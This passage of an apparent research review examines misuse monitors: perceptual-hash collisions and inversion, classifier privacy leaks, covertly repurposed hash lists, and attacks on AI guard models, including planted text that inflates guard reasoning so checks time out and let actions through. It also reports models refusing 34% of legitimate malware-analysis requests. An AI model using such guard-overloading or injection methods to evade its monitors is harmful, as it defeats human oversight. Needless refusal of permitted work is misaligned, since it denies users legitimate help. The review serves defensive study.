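| The same, among 100 million | 5.46% | 0.51% | 16.1% |

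PhotoDNA is clearly better than NeuralHash at recognising near-duplicates, but on faces neither threshold avoids both misses and false collisions. The looser threshold still misses more than a sixth of the near-duplicates and gives 32 times as many false collisions as the stricter one. Prokos and colleagues also saw many misses before they attempted any attacks. PhotoDNA recognised between 34% and 71% of the edited copies of their 157 photographs, depending on the edit.

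Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. The company dropped its scanning plan in 2022, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and Apple has not disclosed what the function now does. A newer version appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. It again gave 12 false collisions on unblurred faces and did worse on blurred ones. Microsoft is talking with the researchers, who say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

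### The claim of one in 50 billion

In 2023 the European Commission gave the European Parliament and the Council a far more favourable figure, saying that PhotoDNA's rate of false positives was "estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to Farid's 2019 written testimony to the US Congress, which does not explain how it was derived. The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. It may have started as a target that people later treated as a measurement, though nobody has shown that.

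Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher than claimed. Whether that is fair depends on what the rate counts. The 202,599 images form about 20.5 billion pairs, and PhotoDNA falsely matched one of them at the stricter threshold. That is an error rate of about one in 20 billion pairs, which is close to the claim, although a single event is a weak basis for any rate. At the looser threshold, the rate was about one in 640 million pairs.

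But a monitor compares each new photo with the whole list, so the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the list. With a million faces on the list, an error rate of one in 20 billion per pair becomes one in 20,000 per photo. The 2008 requirement was about misclassified images, not pairs, and a member of parliament reading the Commission's report would surely have understood it that way. On that reading, the claim fails badly for faces.

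### How far the results apply to real monitors

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not test actual CSAM. They asked organisations that hold it for help but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. They used CelebA instead, a narrow dataset made up mostly of celebrities facing the camera, more than 70% of them white. Such portraits resemble each other more than the pictures in a family album do, so the study may exaggerate how often images of faces collide in practice.

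It may exaggerate the misses too. Some of its near-duplicates are the same photograph with a different filter, but others are separate photographs of one person in almost the same pose, and Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise copies of a single image. The researchers also counted only identical NeuralHash codes as matches. A system that also accepted similar codes would miss fewer copies but make more false matches.

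The researchers calculated the estimates for 100 million images rather than counting collisions in a collection of that size. They worked out how long an ideal code would have to be to collide as often as they had observed, then calculated how often such a code would collide in a larger collection. The method fitted the data well where there were enough collisions to check it, but the estimate for PhotoDNA's stricter threshold is based on one collision.

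Apple's own test found only three false matches when it compared 100 million photographs with codes from NCMEC's collection, and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. If even a tenth of the 100 million had produced false matches at the rate celebrity portraits did when compared with a million others, Apple would have found more than 5,000. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Sarah Jamie Lewis (2021) objected that Apple had not revealed what the photographs showed or how many codes it had compared them with, and that NeuralHash might perform differently on different kinds of image. The face experiments proved her right about the last point. Apple's result and the face results can both be correct if most of Apple's photographs, or most of the NCMEC images, were not close-up faces.

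*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, which covers normal use, not attacks, still calls PhotoDNA an important tool against CSAM and names false positives as the main challenge. The Belgian results don't contradict that. A function that finds three-quarters of near-duplicates is useful to investigators, as long as nobody treats a match as proof.

### From one photo to a whole phone

The length of the list decides how often an innocent person's photos match. On faces, NeuralHash behaves like an ideal code of 30.7 bits, which has about 1.74 billion possible values. Suppose the list contains one million face images. The chance that a harmless face photo matches one of them is then about:

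1,000,000 ÷ 1,740,000,000 ≈ 0.06%

At a rate of 0.06%, a phone with 2,000 such photos would have about one false match on average. If the photos are independent, roughly two in three such phones would have at least one.

This is why Apple required thirty matches before its servers could read anything. An innocent owner of 2,000 face photos would have odds of around 1 in 10³¹ of reaching thirty by chance. Apple chose the number by assuming that one photo in a million would match falsely, which it considered pessimistic, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. The false-match rate in this example is almost 600 times higher than Apple assumed, but the promise would still hold for anyone with fewer than about 10,000 face photos.

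If the list grew to ten million faces, the same phone would produce an average of 11 or 12 false matches, and the chance of reaching thirty would rise to about 3 in a million. A billion such phones would produce about 3,000 wrongly flagged accounts before the second hash and the reviewers checked them.

All of this assumes that each photo matches independently of the others, but real photo libraries contain many similar pictures. A father may take twenty pictures of his daughter in the same chair within a minute. If one of them happens to match a listed image, the others are much more likely to match it too. About a third of the near-duplicates in CelebA shared a code, so the chance that the next similar picture also matches might be closer to one in three than to one in 1,700. A few long bursts of photos could then produce a number of false matches that would be very unlikely among 2,000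 unrelated pictures.

An attacker who can force one match without relying on chance can force thirty and send the images as an album. The threshold makes this more work, but the main protection comes from the second hash and the human reviewer.

A match threshold does not solve the problem of evasion either. Jain and colleagues modelled an innocent person and an offender who each send 1,000 images. The offender's images include 100 illegal ones, all altered using the researchers' evasion attack. The innocent person was about as likely as the offender to reach any given number of matches.

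Many monitors have no such threshold. Anthropic describes a check on images sent to Claude in which one match is enough for a report to NCMEC. Suppose such a service used PhotoDNA at the stricter matching threshold, with a million faces on its list, and received ten million harmless face photos in a day. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found, it would get about 500 false matches, and someone would have to check each one to prevent a false report.

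## Experiments on what detectors reveal or conceal

Child-protection organisations can share hash lists with companies because a hash is supposed to be safe to handle, even when the original image is illegal to possess. Sharing hashes is safe only if nobody can turn them back into images. Victims who submit hashes of their own pictures to stop the pictures from spreading rely on the same assumption.

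### Rebuilding images from their hashes

NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down for people who fear that nude or sexual images taken of them before they turned 18 will appear online. The user selects a picture, and their device computes its PDQ hash. Only the hash goes to NCMEC, and platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and OnlyFans compare it with what their users upload. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. Its website assured users that nobody could recreate their pictures from the hashes.

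Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested whether photographs can be rebuilt from their hashes. For each of four hash functions (PDQ, NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and the older, simpler aHash), they trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes, then gave it the hashes of photographs it had not seen. The rebuilt pictures often shared the original's hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of its background. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics processor released in 2015, so anyone who gets hold of the hashes needs little computing power to carry out the attack.

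The researchers measured the likeness by hashing each rebuilt picture and its original and counting how many digits agreed. Averaged over the three hash functions used for this comparison, the score was 74% for pictures rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes and 60% for those rebuilt from PDQ hashes. These scores overstate the likeness, because the hashes of two unrelated images agree on about half their digits by chance. A random picture would therefore score about 50%, although Hawkes and colleagues interpret that score as recovering half of the image's features. When the comparison used PDQ itself, the pictures rebuilt from PDQ hashes scored only 55%. The visible resemblances are better evidence of a leak, though they don't establish that a stranger could identify the person.

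Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tried to rebuild images of handwritten digits, celebrity faces and varied photographs from their hashes. They had some success with the digits and faces, mainly from PhotoDNA hashes, but could not match even the best rebuilt faces to the right people. The attack failed on the varied photographs.

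The two results are compatible. A generator trained only on faces will produce a face from any hash, and the hash helps it get the hair and outline roughly right. A generator trained on pictures that have little in common has much less information to work from. Neither team tested intimate images. Hawkes and colleagues expect the method would also work on whole bodies, but they left that for later research.

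A hash can reveal something about the picture, so NCMEC's flat assurance was too strong. But Hawkes and colleagues also go beyond what they showed when they advise treating hashes almost as carefully as the original images. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and had received no reply when they finished the paper.

Inversion methods have since improved. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports producing realistic images that fit the codes of neural hash functions and show the same kind of subject as the original images, though such images can still differ from the originals.

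### Why a longer code reveals more

A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes, so it must carry some information about how a picture looks. Its length limits how much. A NeuralHash code is 96 bits, or 12 bytes, about enough for twelve letters of plain text. PDQ uses 32 bytes and PhotoDNA 144, while a phone photograph usually takes up millions. None of these codes can contain the whole picture, so a generator that reconstructs a picture from its hash has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about other pictures.

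Madden and colleagues found that longer codes allowed better reconstructions. They used a structural similarity score, which compares patterns of light and dark and gives identical pictures a score of 1:

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of code in bits | 1,152 | 256 | 96 |
| Similarity of rebuilt faces | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Similarity of rebuilt varied photographs | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

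They conclude that shorter codes are always preferable. For privacy alone that makes sense, but a short code also causes more false matches. Suppose a system accepts only identical codes and spreads images evenly over all codes of *n* bits. The chance that a harmless photo matches something on the list is then about:

number of listed images ÷ 2ⁿ

With a million listed images, keeping the chance of a false match to one in a trillion takes about 60 bits. NeuralHash uses more than that, but its codes for different faces are so similar that it tells faces apart only as well as a much shorter code would. Adding bits can separate faces better, but someone trying to reconstruct a face from its code can also use whatever those bits record about it.

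A code's length only sets an upper limit on how much it leaks about a picture. In the experiments by Hawkes and colleagues, pictures rebuilt from NeuralHash codes scored higher on average than those rebuilt from PDQ codes, even though PDQ's codes are much longer. A long code doesn't guarantee few false matches either, since PhotoDNA at its looser threshold gave more false matches on faces than NeuralHash did. The information the bits record and the threshold for a match also matter.

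Madden and colleagues propose changing some of the digits at random. Changing a tenth of them made the rebuilt faces look quite different from the originals. But it would also make a genuine copy's code differ more from the one on the list, so the company would have to loosen its threshold or miss more copies.

A hash can also reveal information about an image even if no one reconstructs the image. According to Hawkes and colleagues, the earlier attack on NeuralHash by Struppek and colleagues could be used to identify the kind of thing an image showed for up to 52% of the hashes in some categories. Madden and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found PhotoDNA resistant to this kind of attack.

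### What text classifiers give away

A text classifier returns a label or a score, so it can't simply repeat its training examples as a chatbot sometimes can. Researchers have mostly tested two narrower leaks. They have tried to fill in the rest of a training sentence when they already knew most of it, and to find out whether a text they had was in the training data.

Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, trained a classifier to sort 10,000 Reddit posts by forum. They planted a ten-word nonsense sentence 100 times among the posts, then tried to recover its ending from the classifier's scores. They counted a recovery as successful if the right answer was among their top 100 guesses. At the best setting, they recovered the last word in nine of ten runs and the last two words in three of ten. They never recovered the last three words. When they planted the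 sentence only ten times, they recovered the last word in one of ten runs.

Even those results depended on variants of the sentence that the researchers had also planted in other forums. Without the variants, the success rate for the last word fell to one in ten, even with 100 repetitions.

Elmahdy and Salem (2023), in *Deconstructing Classifiers*, assumed an attacker who had a complete copy of the classifier and wanted to recover one missing word in a sentence from the training data. In one test, they planted "My social security number is 1968" 100 times among Yelp reviews. The correct number ranked about 16th on average in the attacker's list of candidates. The last word of "Annabelle buys paranormal UFO towels" ranked about 3,150th on average. A real user's secret would normally appear only once in the training data.

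Attackers may be able to recover more than these experiments show. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack called Text Revealer that reconstructed private text from transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The most direct evidence on misuse monitors comes from *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of whether safety classifiers reveal which conversations they were trained on. The researchers trained their own classifiers from open models on public collections of harmful requests, attempts to get past safeguards, and conversations about emotional distress. They then took the role of an attacker who has a copy of a conversation and wants to know whether it was in the training data.

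For a classifier that detects distressed users, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations at a false positive rate of 5%, 3.5 times as many as the best earlier methods. The leak was largest for borderline conversations, because a classifier tends to memorise examples it can't classify by a general rule. The attack concentrates on such cases, so the 19% figure does not apply to all the training data.

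How much an attacker learns from this depends on what share of the conversations they test were in the training data. If half were, 19 correct identifications would come with five wrong ones. If only one in a hundred was, 19 correct identifications would come with about 495 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of the identifications would be right. The attack could still hurt someone whose transcript the attacker has obtained, since it could suggest that a company had labelled the conversation as a sign of distress.

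The attacker also needs to see the classifier's probabilities and to have a similar classifier for comparison. Similar classifiers are easy to get because companies publish them. The probabilities are harder to get from a commercial chatbot, whose users normally see only an answer or a refusal.

Hughes and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the classifier's output weakened the attack slightly and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. More noise gave more protection. Copying rare training examples to make up for a shortage made the leak much worse, while having a language model paraphrase them reduced it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described earlier, were trained on questions and answers written by a model, so they can leak fewer users' secrets.

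None of these experiments tried to extract technical details about weapons or cyberattacks from a classifier, so it is unknown whether a misuse monitor could leak them. The clearest published case of a detector being used for the opposite purpose comes from drug research. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, describes how Urbina and colleagues (2022) used a model built to predict toxicity to propose toxic molecules, which nobody synthesised.

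A classifier can leak far more if someone built it to leak. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) considered a malicious supplier of training software who never sees the customer's data but later obtains the finished model. They recovered 70% of the 10,000 training documents from one of their text classifiers. It was as accurate as a normal classifier, so a customer who tested only its accuracy would not have noticed the leak.

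### A hash function that also recognises a face

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023), three of the researchers who had studied evasion built a hash function with a hidden second purpose. It finds copies of listed images, but it also recognises a chosen person in photographs that were not used to train it. A government might want such a function if the law let it supply the scanning software for everyone's phone.

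The researchers trained ten of these functions, each to recognise a different person. The median function flagged 67% of new photographs of its target, whereas an ordinary hash function flagged about 1%. It also detected altered copies about as well as the ordinary function, finding 49.3% of them in a standard test compared with 49.5%. A single function trained to recognise all ten people flagged 51% of their photographs.

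In a test that included photographs of more than 7,000 other people, however, about half of the pictures that the median function matched to its target showed someone else. Results varied widely from target to target. An intelligence agency looking for one person might accept such errors, since it could sort through the matches afterwards.

The attacker would need a lot of access. They would have to supply the hash function, add at least one image to the list and receive the pictures the system flagged. They would also need photographs of the target. The main experiment used 100. With only 25, the share of new photographs flagged fell to 35%.

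An inspector could easily miss the hidden purpose. The attacker could use a forced collision to give the added image the code that the scheme needs, so the image would still look like ordinary illegal material. The altered function flagged about 2,770 harmless images per million, slightly fewer than the ordinary one, so the number of false alarms would not reveal the change. Its internal activity also looked normal when it processed pictures of other people.

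But Jain and colleagues don't claim that it is undetectable. An inspector with photographs of the target would quickly see that the system flagged them far too often. The difficulty is knowing whose photographs to try. An inspector could test the faces of prominent journalists and opposition politicians, but not those of everyone a government might want to find.

This weakens Levy and Robinson's proposal that child-protection organisations vouch for the list, because a list containing only illegal images could still be used to find a dissident. Somebody would also have to check the hash function, and preferably how its supplier trained it. A simpler function such as PDQ, which does not use a neural network, would probably make the trick harder, though Jain and colleagues think it might still be possible.

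### A hash list that reveals where people are

An attacker who can't change the hash function might still change the list of hashes to match. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested whether an altered list could expose photographs taken at a particular place. If it could, every visitor's phone might become a surveillance camera without the visitor knowing. The attacker would see the pictures and the people in them. If the system also reported account names, the attacker would learn who took the pictures.

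The researchers made a mock list of 100,000 images, with animal photographs standing in for illegal ones, and added 5,000 entries whose codes resembled those of photographs from the chosen place. They tested this on the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the pyramids at Giza, Stonehenge, the Lennon Wall in Prague and two ordinary rooms. At the four tourist sites, the altered list matched an average of 32% of visitors' photographs with either NeuralHash or PDQ. In the rooms, which the researchers had filmed in detail beforehand, it matched about 71% with NeuralHash and 44% with PDQ.

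The method worked less well when the lighting or furniture had changed or when less of the background was visible. In one test with NeuralHash, the rate fell from 65% to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero when they filled more than about a third, so the method would usually miss close-up selfies.

Hooda and colleagues used settings that favoured the attacker. Their matching thresholds flagged about 1% of harmless images. At WhatsApp's 2017 traffic, that would mean 45 million false alarms a day, so no company could run such a system. The researchers also let NeuralHash codes match when up to a tenth of their digits differed, whereas Apple's design required identical codes.

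A stricter threshold would reduce the danger, but the researchers estimate that a system using NeuralHash would lose most of its ability to recognise edited images if the threshold were strict enough to bring the surveillance rate down far enough. Its detection rate for moderately edited images would fall from about 40% to 2%.

The attacker does not need to change the hash function, but does need a way to get thousands of images onto the list, photographs of the place, and access to whatever the system flags. Hooda and colleagues have in mind a government, a police force or a corrupt employee. The attack depends mainly on the number of added entries, so on a large list they could make up much less than 5% of the total. Jain and colleagues cite reports that NCMEC's collection holds more than 5 million hashes, and 5,000 entries would be 0.1% of that.

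An inspector would find nothing wrong with the hash function and would see apparently illegal material in the listed images. The organisation that compiles the list would be more likely to notice, because a single supplier would be sending it thousands of slightly distorted images. But no such organisation took part in either experiment, so nobody knows how many of the altered images would have passed review.

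The scheme would be most obvious to a reviewer who opened the flagged pictures and found tourists in front of the Leaning Tower. An independent reviewer could raise the alarm after seeing a few dozen. Hooda and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the review, either because the pictures go straight to a government agency or because the reviewer works for the agency.

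## Experiments on AI classifiers and guard models as targets

To turn a hash-matching system against someone, an attacker has to tamper with an image, the hash function or the list. A monitor that reads text can be attacked through the text itself. Much of that text comes from strangers, because classifiers like Anthropic's also check the files and web pages that the model reads. An attacker who plants certain words there might make the monitor refuse an innocent person's requests, or give it so much to process that the person's work stops.

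### False alarms caused on purpose

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could cut one user off from an AI service by making the service's safeguards refuse everything that user asks. In their main experiments, the attacker can secretly add a short piece of text to the user's requests, for example after breaking into the user's software. The researchers counted how many harmless requests, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, the safeguard refused with the text added.

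Their main target was Llama Guard, a family of guard models that Meta publishes for anyone to use. A guard model is a language model that classifies another model's inputs, outputs or actions. When the attacker had a copy of Llama Guard 3 to study, the model refused more than 97% of the harmless requests in the settings most favourable to the attack. Newer versions did worse. The average refusal rate across the seven settings tested rose from 76% with the first Llama Guard to 93% with the third. Zhang and colleagues think that developers had worked on catching more of the dangerous requests and paid little attention to false alarms that attackers cause deliberately.

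An attacker who could only send queries to Llama Guard 3 got it to refuse between 51% and 87% of harmless requests. The same approach got GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that relied on its own training to refuse, to turn down at most 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protected GPT-4o, but it is not one of OpenAI's reasoning models, so the explanation is doubtful. Tampering with a model's training made the older GPT-3.5 refuse up to 78% of harmless requests, compared with up to 12.5% for GPT-4o.

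Existing defences reduced the attack's success, but two of them also made the safeguard so inaccurate that it caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

These numbers are alarming for the guard models, but the attacker must first be able to rewrite a user's requests or retrain the model, and someone with that much access can usually do worse things than cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues respond that refusals are harder to notice than a crash, though they also say that a manual check of the user's software would find the added text. The danger would be greater if text on an ordinary web page had the same effect, because the attacker wouldn't need to break into anything.

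The researchers measured only refusals. On a commercial service, flags can also lead to a closed account, so an attacker might use them to get someone banned. A human reviewer would find a mathematics problem with some odd words attached, which should protect the user if the review happens before the company acts.

### Overloading a guard model

Guard models matter most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running programs or filling in forms. Many agents now need a guard model's approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, have used this kind of classifier by default on several plans since 14 August 2026.

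*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that an outsider can make an agent wait by planting text in something it will read, such as a web page or a file. The attacker controls nothing else. The planted text led guard models to write far more analysis than usual before they reached a verdict. Across the eight models in the main results, the analysis grew to between 13 and 63 times its normal length. The researchers also tried six earlier methods of slowing down language models on one of the eight, and these lengthened the analysis to at most 1.2 times normal.

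The attacker did not need access to each model. Text developed against one open model also worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, though the researchers tested only these cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not the companies' best.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked complete agent systems. In a system of several cooperating agents, the slowest check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. On average, checks in that system took between 1.6 and 10 times as long as usual, depending on where the attacker had planted the text. An agent that shopped on a test website waited an average of 35 seconds per step, up from 1.3 seconds.

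When several agents shared one guard, a single planted document also delayed agents that never read it by about two minutes and cut the system's total output by 23%. In a programming agent, the planted text sits in a project file and can affect every developer whose agent later reads that file. There the attack also made the guard rate harmless actions as medium or high risk, whereas it had rated none as high risk before.

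### Failing open or failing closed

Any system with a monitor needs a rule for what happens when the monitor returns no verdict. An attacker who can disable the monitor can shut down the whole service if the system is set to stop ("fail closed"), or make it run unguarded if it is set to carry on ("fail open").

Zhou and colleagues tried both rules for late verdicts on their test website, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When a late verdict meant "allow", ten checks timed out during one 11-step purchase, and the agent entered payment details and bought the goods without any review. When it meant "block", the system stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished three of its ten shopping tasks, compared with five when nobody was attacking. With so few tasks, the blocked actions are better evidence of the damage. In another experiment, a guard that had used up its allowance of text let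 through malicious content that it would normally have blocked, so overloading a guard can also be a way to get past it.

The researchers conclude that the attacker wins under either rule. That is true if the attacker is satisfied with either result, but the two results don't harm the victim equally. A shopper can repeat a blocked purchase the next day, while a fraudulent payment may be hard to recover. A designer can also set a different rule for each type of action, letting an agent keep reading when the guard is late but stopping it before it pays for something or deletes a file. The attacker could still cause delays.

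Another option is to ask a person. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. The system can then keep running without going unguarded, but manual approval uses up time the agent was supposed to save. It also depends on someone being available and still reading the requests after many of them.

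For a chatbot's weapons classifier, failing closed is easier to defend. If the chatbot withholds answers while the classifier is down, a nursing student has to wait for an answer about nerve agents. If the company let the chatbot answer anyway, no requests would be screened, including those from the few people it built the classifier to stop.

### Why following instructions makes a monitor easier to attack

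A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one stream of text. The security company ESET describes the lack of a dependable boundary between the two as an architectural weakness in today's models. A guard model is supposed to treat a web page as evidence, but text on the page can still change how the guard behaves. If the guard writes out its reasoning before it decides, that text can also make the reasoning much longer.

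A simple scoring model gives an attacker less to exploit. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, returns only a number, so it has no written reasoning to prolong. One of Zhou and colleagues' tests supports this. A guard trained to give a short verdict resisted the planted text, and the researchers slowed it down only by also interfering with how its software generated output, which a web page alone cannot do.

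Short answers protect a monitor against overload, but its verdicts can still be wrong. Llama Guard, which also gives a short verdict, refused almost everything in the experiments on false alarms. Simple classifiers are also worse at judging an agent's actions, because the same command may be routine in one project and destructive in another. Developers use reasoning guards because they can take this context into account.

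It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable models make it worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In a comparison on the shopping website, the attack slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 28 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 7.

A company can also keep hostile text away from the guard. According to The Decoder, Claude Code's classifier by design does not receive the output of the agent's tools, so the contents of a file or web page cannot manipulate it directly. Planted text may still mislead the agent, but the classifier can check the action the agent then proposes. However, the classifier has less information for judging whether an action makes sense.

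### What Constitutional Classifiers prevent

Removing the monitors would end all these attacks, but also the protection the monitors give. The best evidence of that protection concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described earlier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the first version of the classifiers. The classifiers thus stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets answers to most of a set of forbidden questions instead of just one.

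For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. The testers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. No attack succeeded on all eight questions, but one succeeded on more than five, which the researchers class as a high-risk vulnerability. The tester who found it needed 30 hours.

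This is strong evidence that the classifiers are hard to beat, but weaker evidence that the 2026 version is harder to beat than its predecessor. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is also rough because the two systems protected different models.

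Evasion remains possible, as Anthropic says it is for every AI system on the market. An intermediate version also went through the reward programme without anyone finding a jailbreak that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A record of failed attempts shows how much work an attack takes, and that work is a major obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a government.

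These testers were trying to get forbidden answers out of the model, not to make the classifier refuse other people's harmless questions, so their results cannot show how well it would withstand the kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues used on Llama Guard. A company that tests only for evasion could improve its score while making it easier for attackers to trigger false alarms.

### Signs of such attacks outside the laboratory

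Success rates from these experiments don't measure how often people attempt such attacks, but some people do. Security teams now use language models to examine suspicious files, and malware authors have begun to plant text meant to make those models refuse. In June, Cohen (2026) reported this tactic in a new wave of malware called Shai-Hulud, in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. ESET later found a similar attempt in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. These attackers try to use a safeguard against misuse to hinder defenders, who already have trouble with ordinary refusals. In the tests for *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 34% of legitimate requests for malware analysis.

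Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, argues that a refusal may slow or halt an investigation while the attacker completes the attack. But provoking a refusal works only on badly designed systems. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) points out that conventional detection methods still find the malware. ESET advises security teams to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, which is a form of failing closed.

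The best figures on such malware come from *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which studied 84 samples that Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained text meant to mislead AI analysis, though not always by causing a refusal. The most effective techniques worked in about 35% of test runs. That rate applies only to Cisco's tests, and its researchers found the 84 samples by searching specifically for malware containing such text.

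A count of samples can be misleading about how common an attack is. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the security group Unit 42 collected 405 pieces of malware that involved AI in some way, but only 12 had appeared on the customer computers it protects. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or submissions by researchers. A real rate of attacks on misuse monitors would have to come from the companies that run the monitors, and a deliberately caused false alarm may look just like an ordinary one in their records.

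## Error rates measured in deployed systems

The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages required companies that relied on it to report their error rates every year. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the 2023 and 2024 figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. The figures come from real traffic, though they cover messages between people, not chats with an AI model. They show how much an error rate depends on the way a company calculates it.

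### What the companies told the EU

Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, which is the share of the content it acted on that it later restored after users appealed. It treated about 1.5 million pieces of content linked to EU users as CSAM that year and restored about 1,800 of them. The same calculation gave 0.32% for 2023.

Meta therefore counts an error only if a user appealed the decision and Meta then reversed it. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, or 5%, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those, or about 1,800. If the other 95% contained mistakes at the same rate, Meta made about 35,000 wrong decisions in total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they shared abuse images have little reason to appeal. But some innocent people don't appeal either, perhaps from embarrassment or because they expect to lose, so the real number is unknown.

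This method also gives a company a lower error rate when fewer users appeal. The share of decisions that users appealed fell from 7% in 2023 to 5% in 2024. That drop would have cut Meta's calculated error rate by more than a quarter even if its monitor had not improved.

Google's figure comes from human review rather than complaints. Its hash-matching system flagged 1,834 items in 2024, and reviewers failed to confirm 10 of them as CSAM, an error rate of 0.54%. In 2023, they failed to confirm 18 of 1,576, or 1.14%. The apparent improvement may be due to chance because there were so few errors. These reviews measure precision directly, and the 2024 result of more than 99% is very good. The figures cover only known images, which are the easiest to detect.

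Yubo reported on the harder task of finding new images and grooming. Its moderators took no action on 20% of automatic flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-safety organisations, calls it a myth that detecting new CSAM will lead to many false positives. Yubo's figures give the coalition's view some support. But Yubo has many teenage users, so groomers probably look for victims there, and the same detector would have lower precision on a service where grooming is rarer.

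The other two companies' answers are of little use. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, which it got by dividing zero reversed decisions by zero appeals. Another table in the same report lists one complaint against LinkedIn for 2024. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, though it had reversed its first decision on 34 items.

The European Commission says its table of error rates reflects only the technology's accuracy, before any human review. That is true of Google's and Yubo's figures, but Meta and LinkedIn counted the results of appeals. The Commission had already encountered incompatible data in its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023). It then drew up a standard form, but the companies did not use it for 2024, arguing that it arrived too late in the year.

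### Reports that German police found were not criminal

Police figures show how many irrelevant reports get past the companies' own checks. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 48% were not, according to its joint press release with the interior ministry and the commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023, 89,336 of the 180,287 reports Germany received were relevant, or just under half, according to a government answer published by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025).

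The proportion has hardly changed since. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) found that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026 and that about half were not criminally relevant. Meister, who writes for the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, calls the irrelevant ones false reports.

That description is fair from the point of view of the people in the reports, whose private pictures or messages reached the police although they had committed no crime. It is less fair as a judgment of the scanners' accuracy, because a scanner may correctly match an image that breaks a platform's rules but not German law. Sweden similarly told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law. The 48% therefore measures how often reporting was unnecessary by German standards, not how often the software misidentified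 content.

Even fewer reports become cases. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said the office passed cases to the German states about 16,000 times in 2024, or one for every 13 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Denmark received 10,918 reports that year and opened 2,097 cases, or one for every five. These ratios don't measure errors either, because several reports can concern the same user, as Sweden also pointed out, and the police sometimes can't identify the user. Münch said that 75% of leads currently result in an identified suspect.

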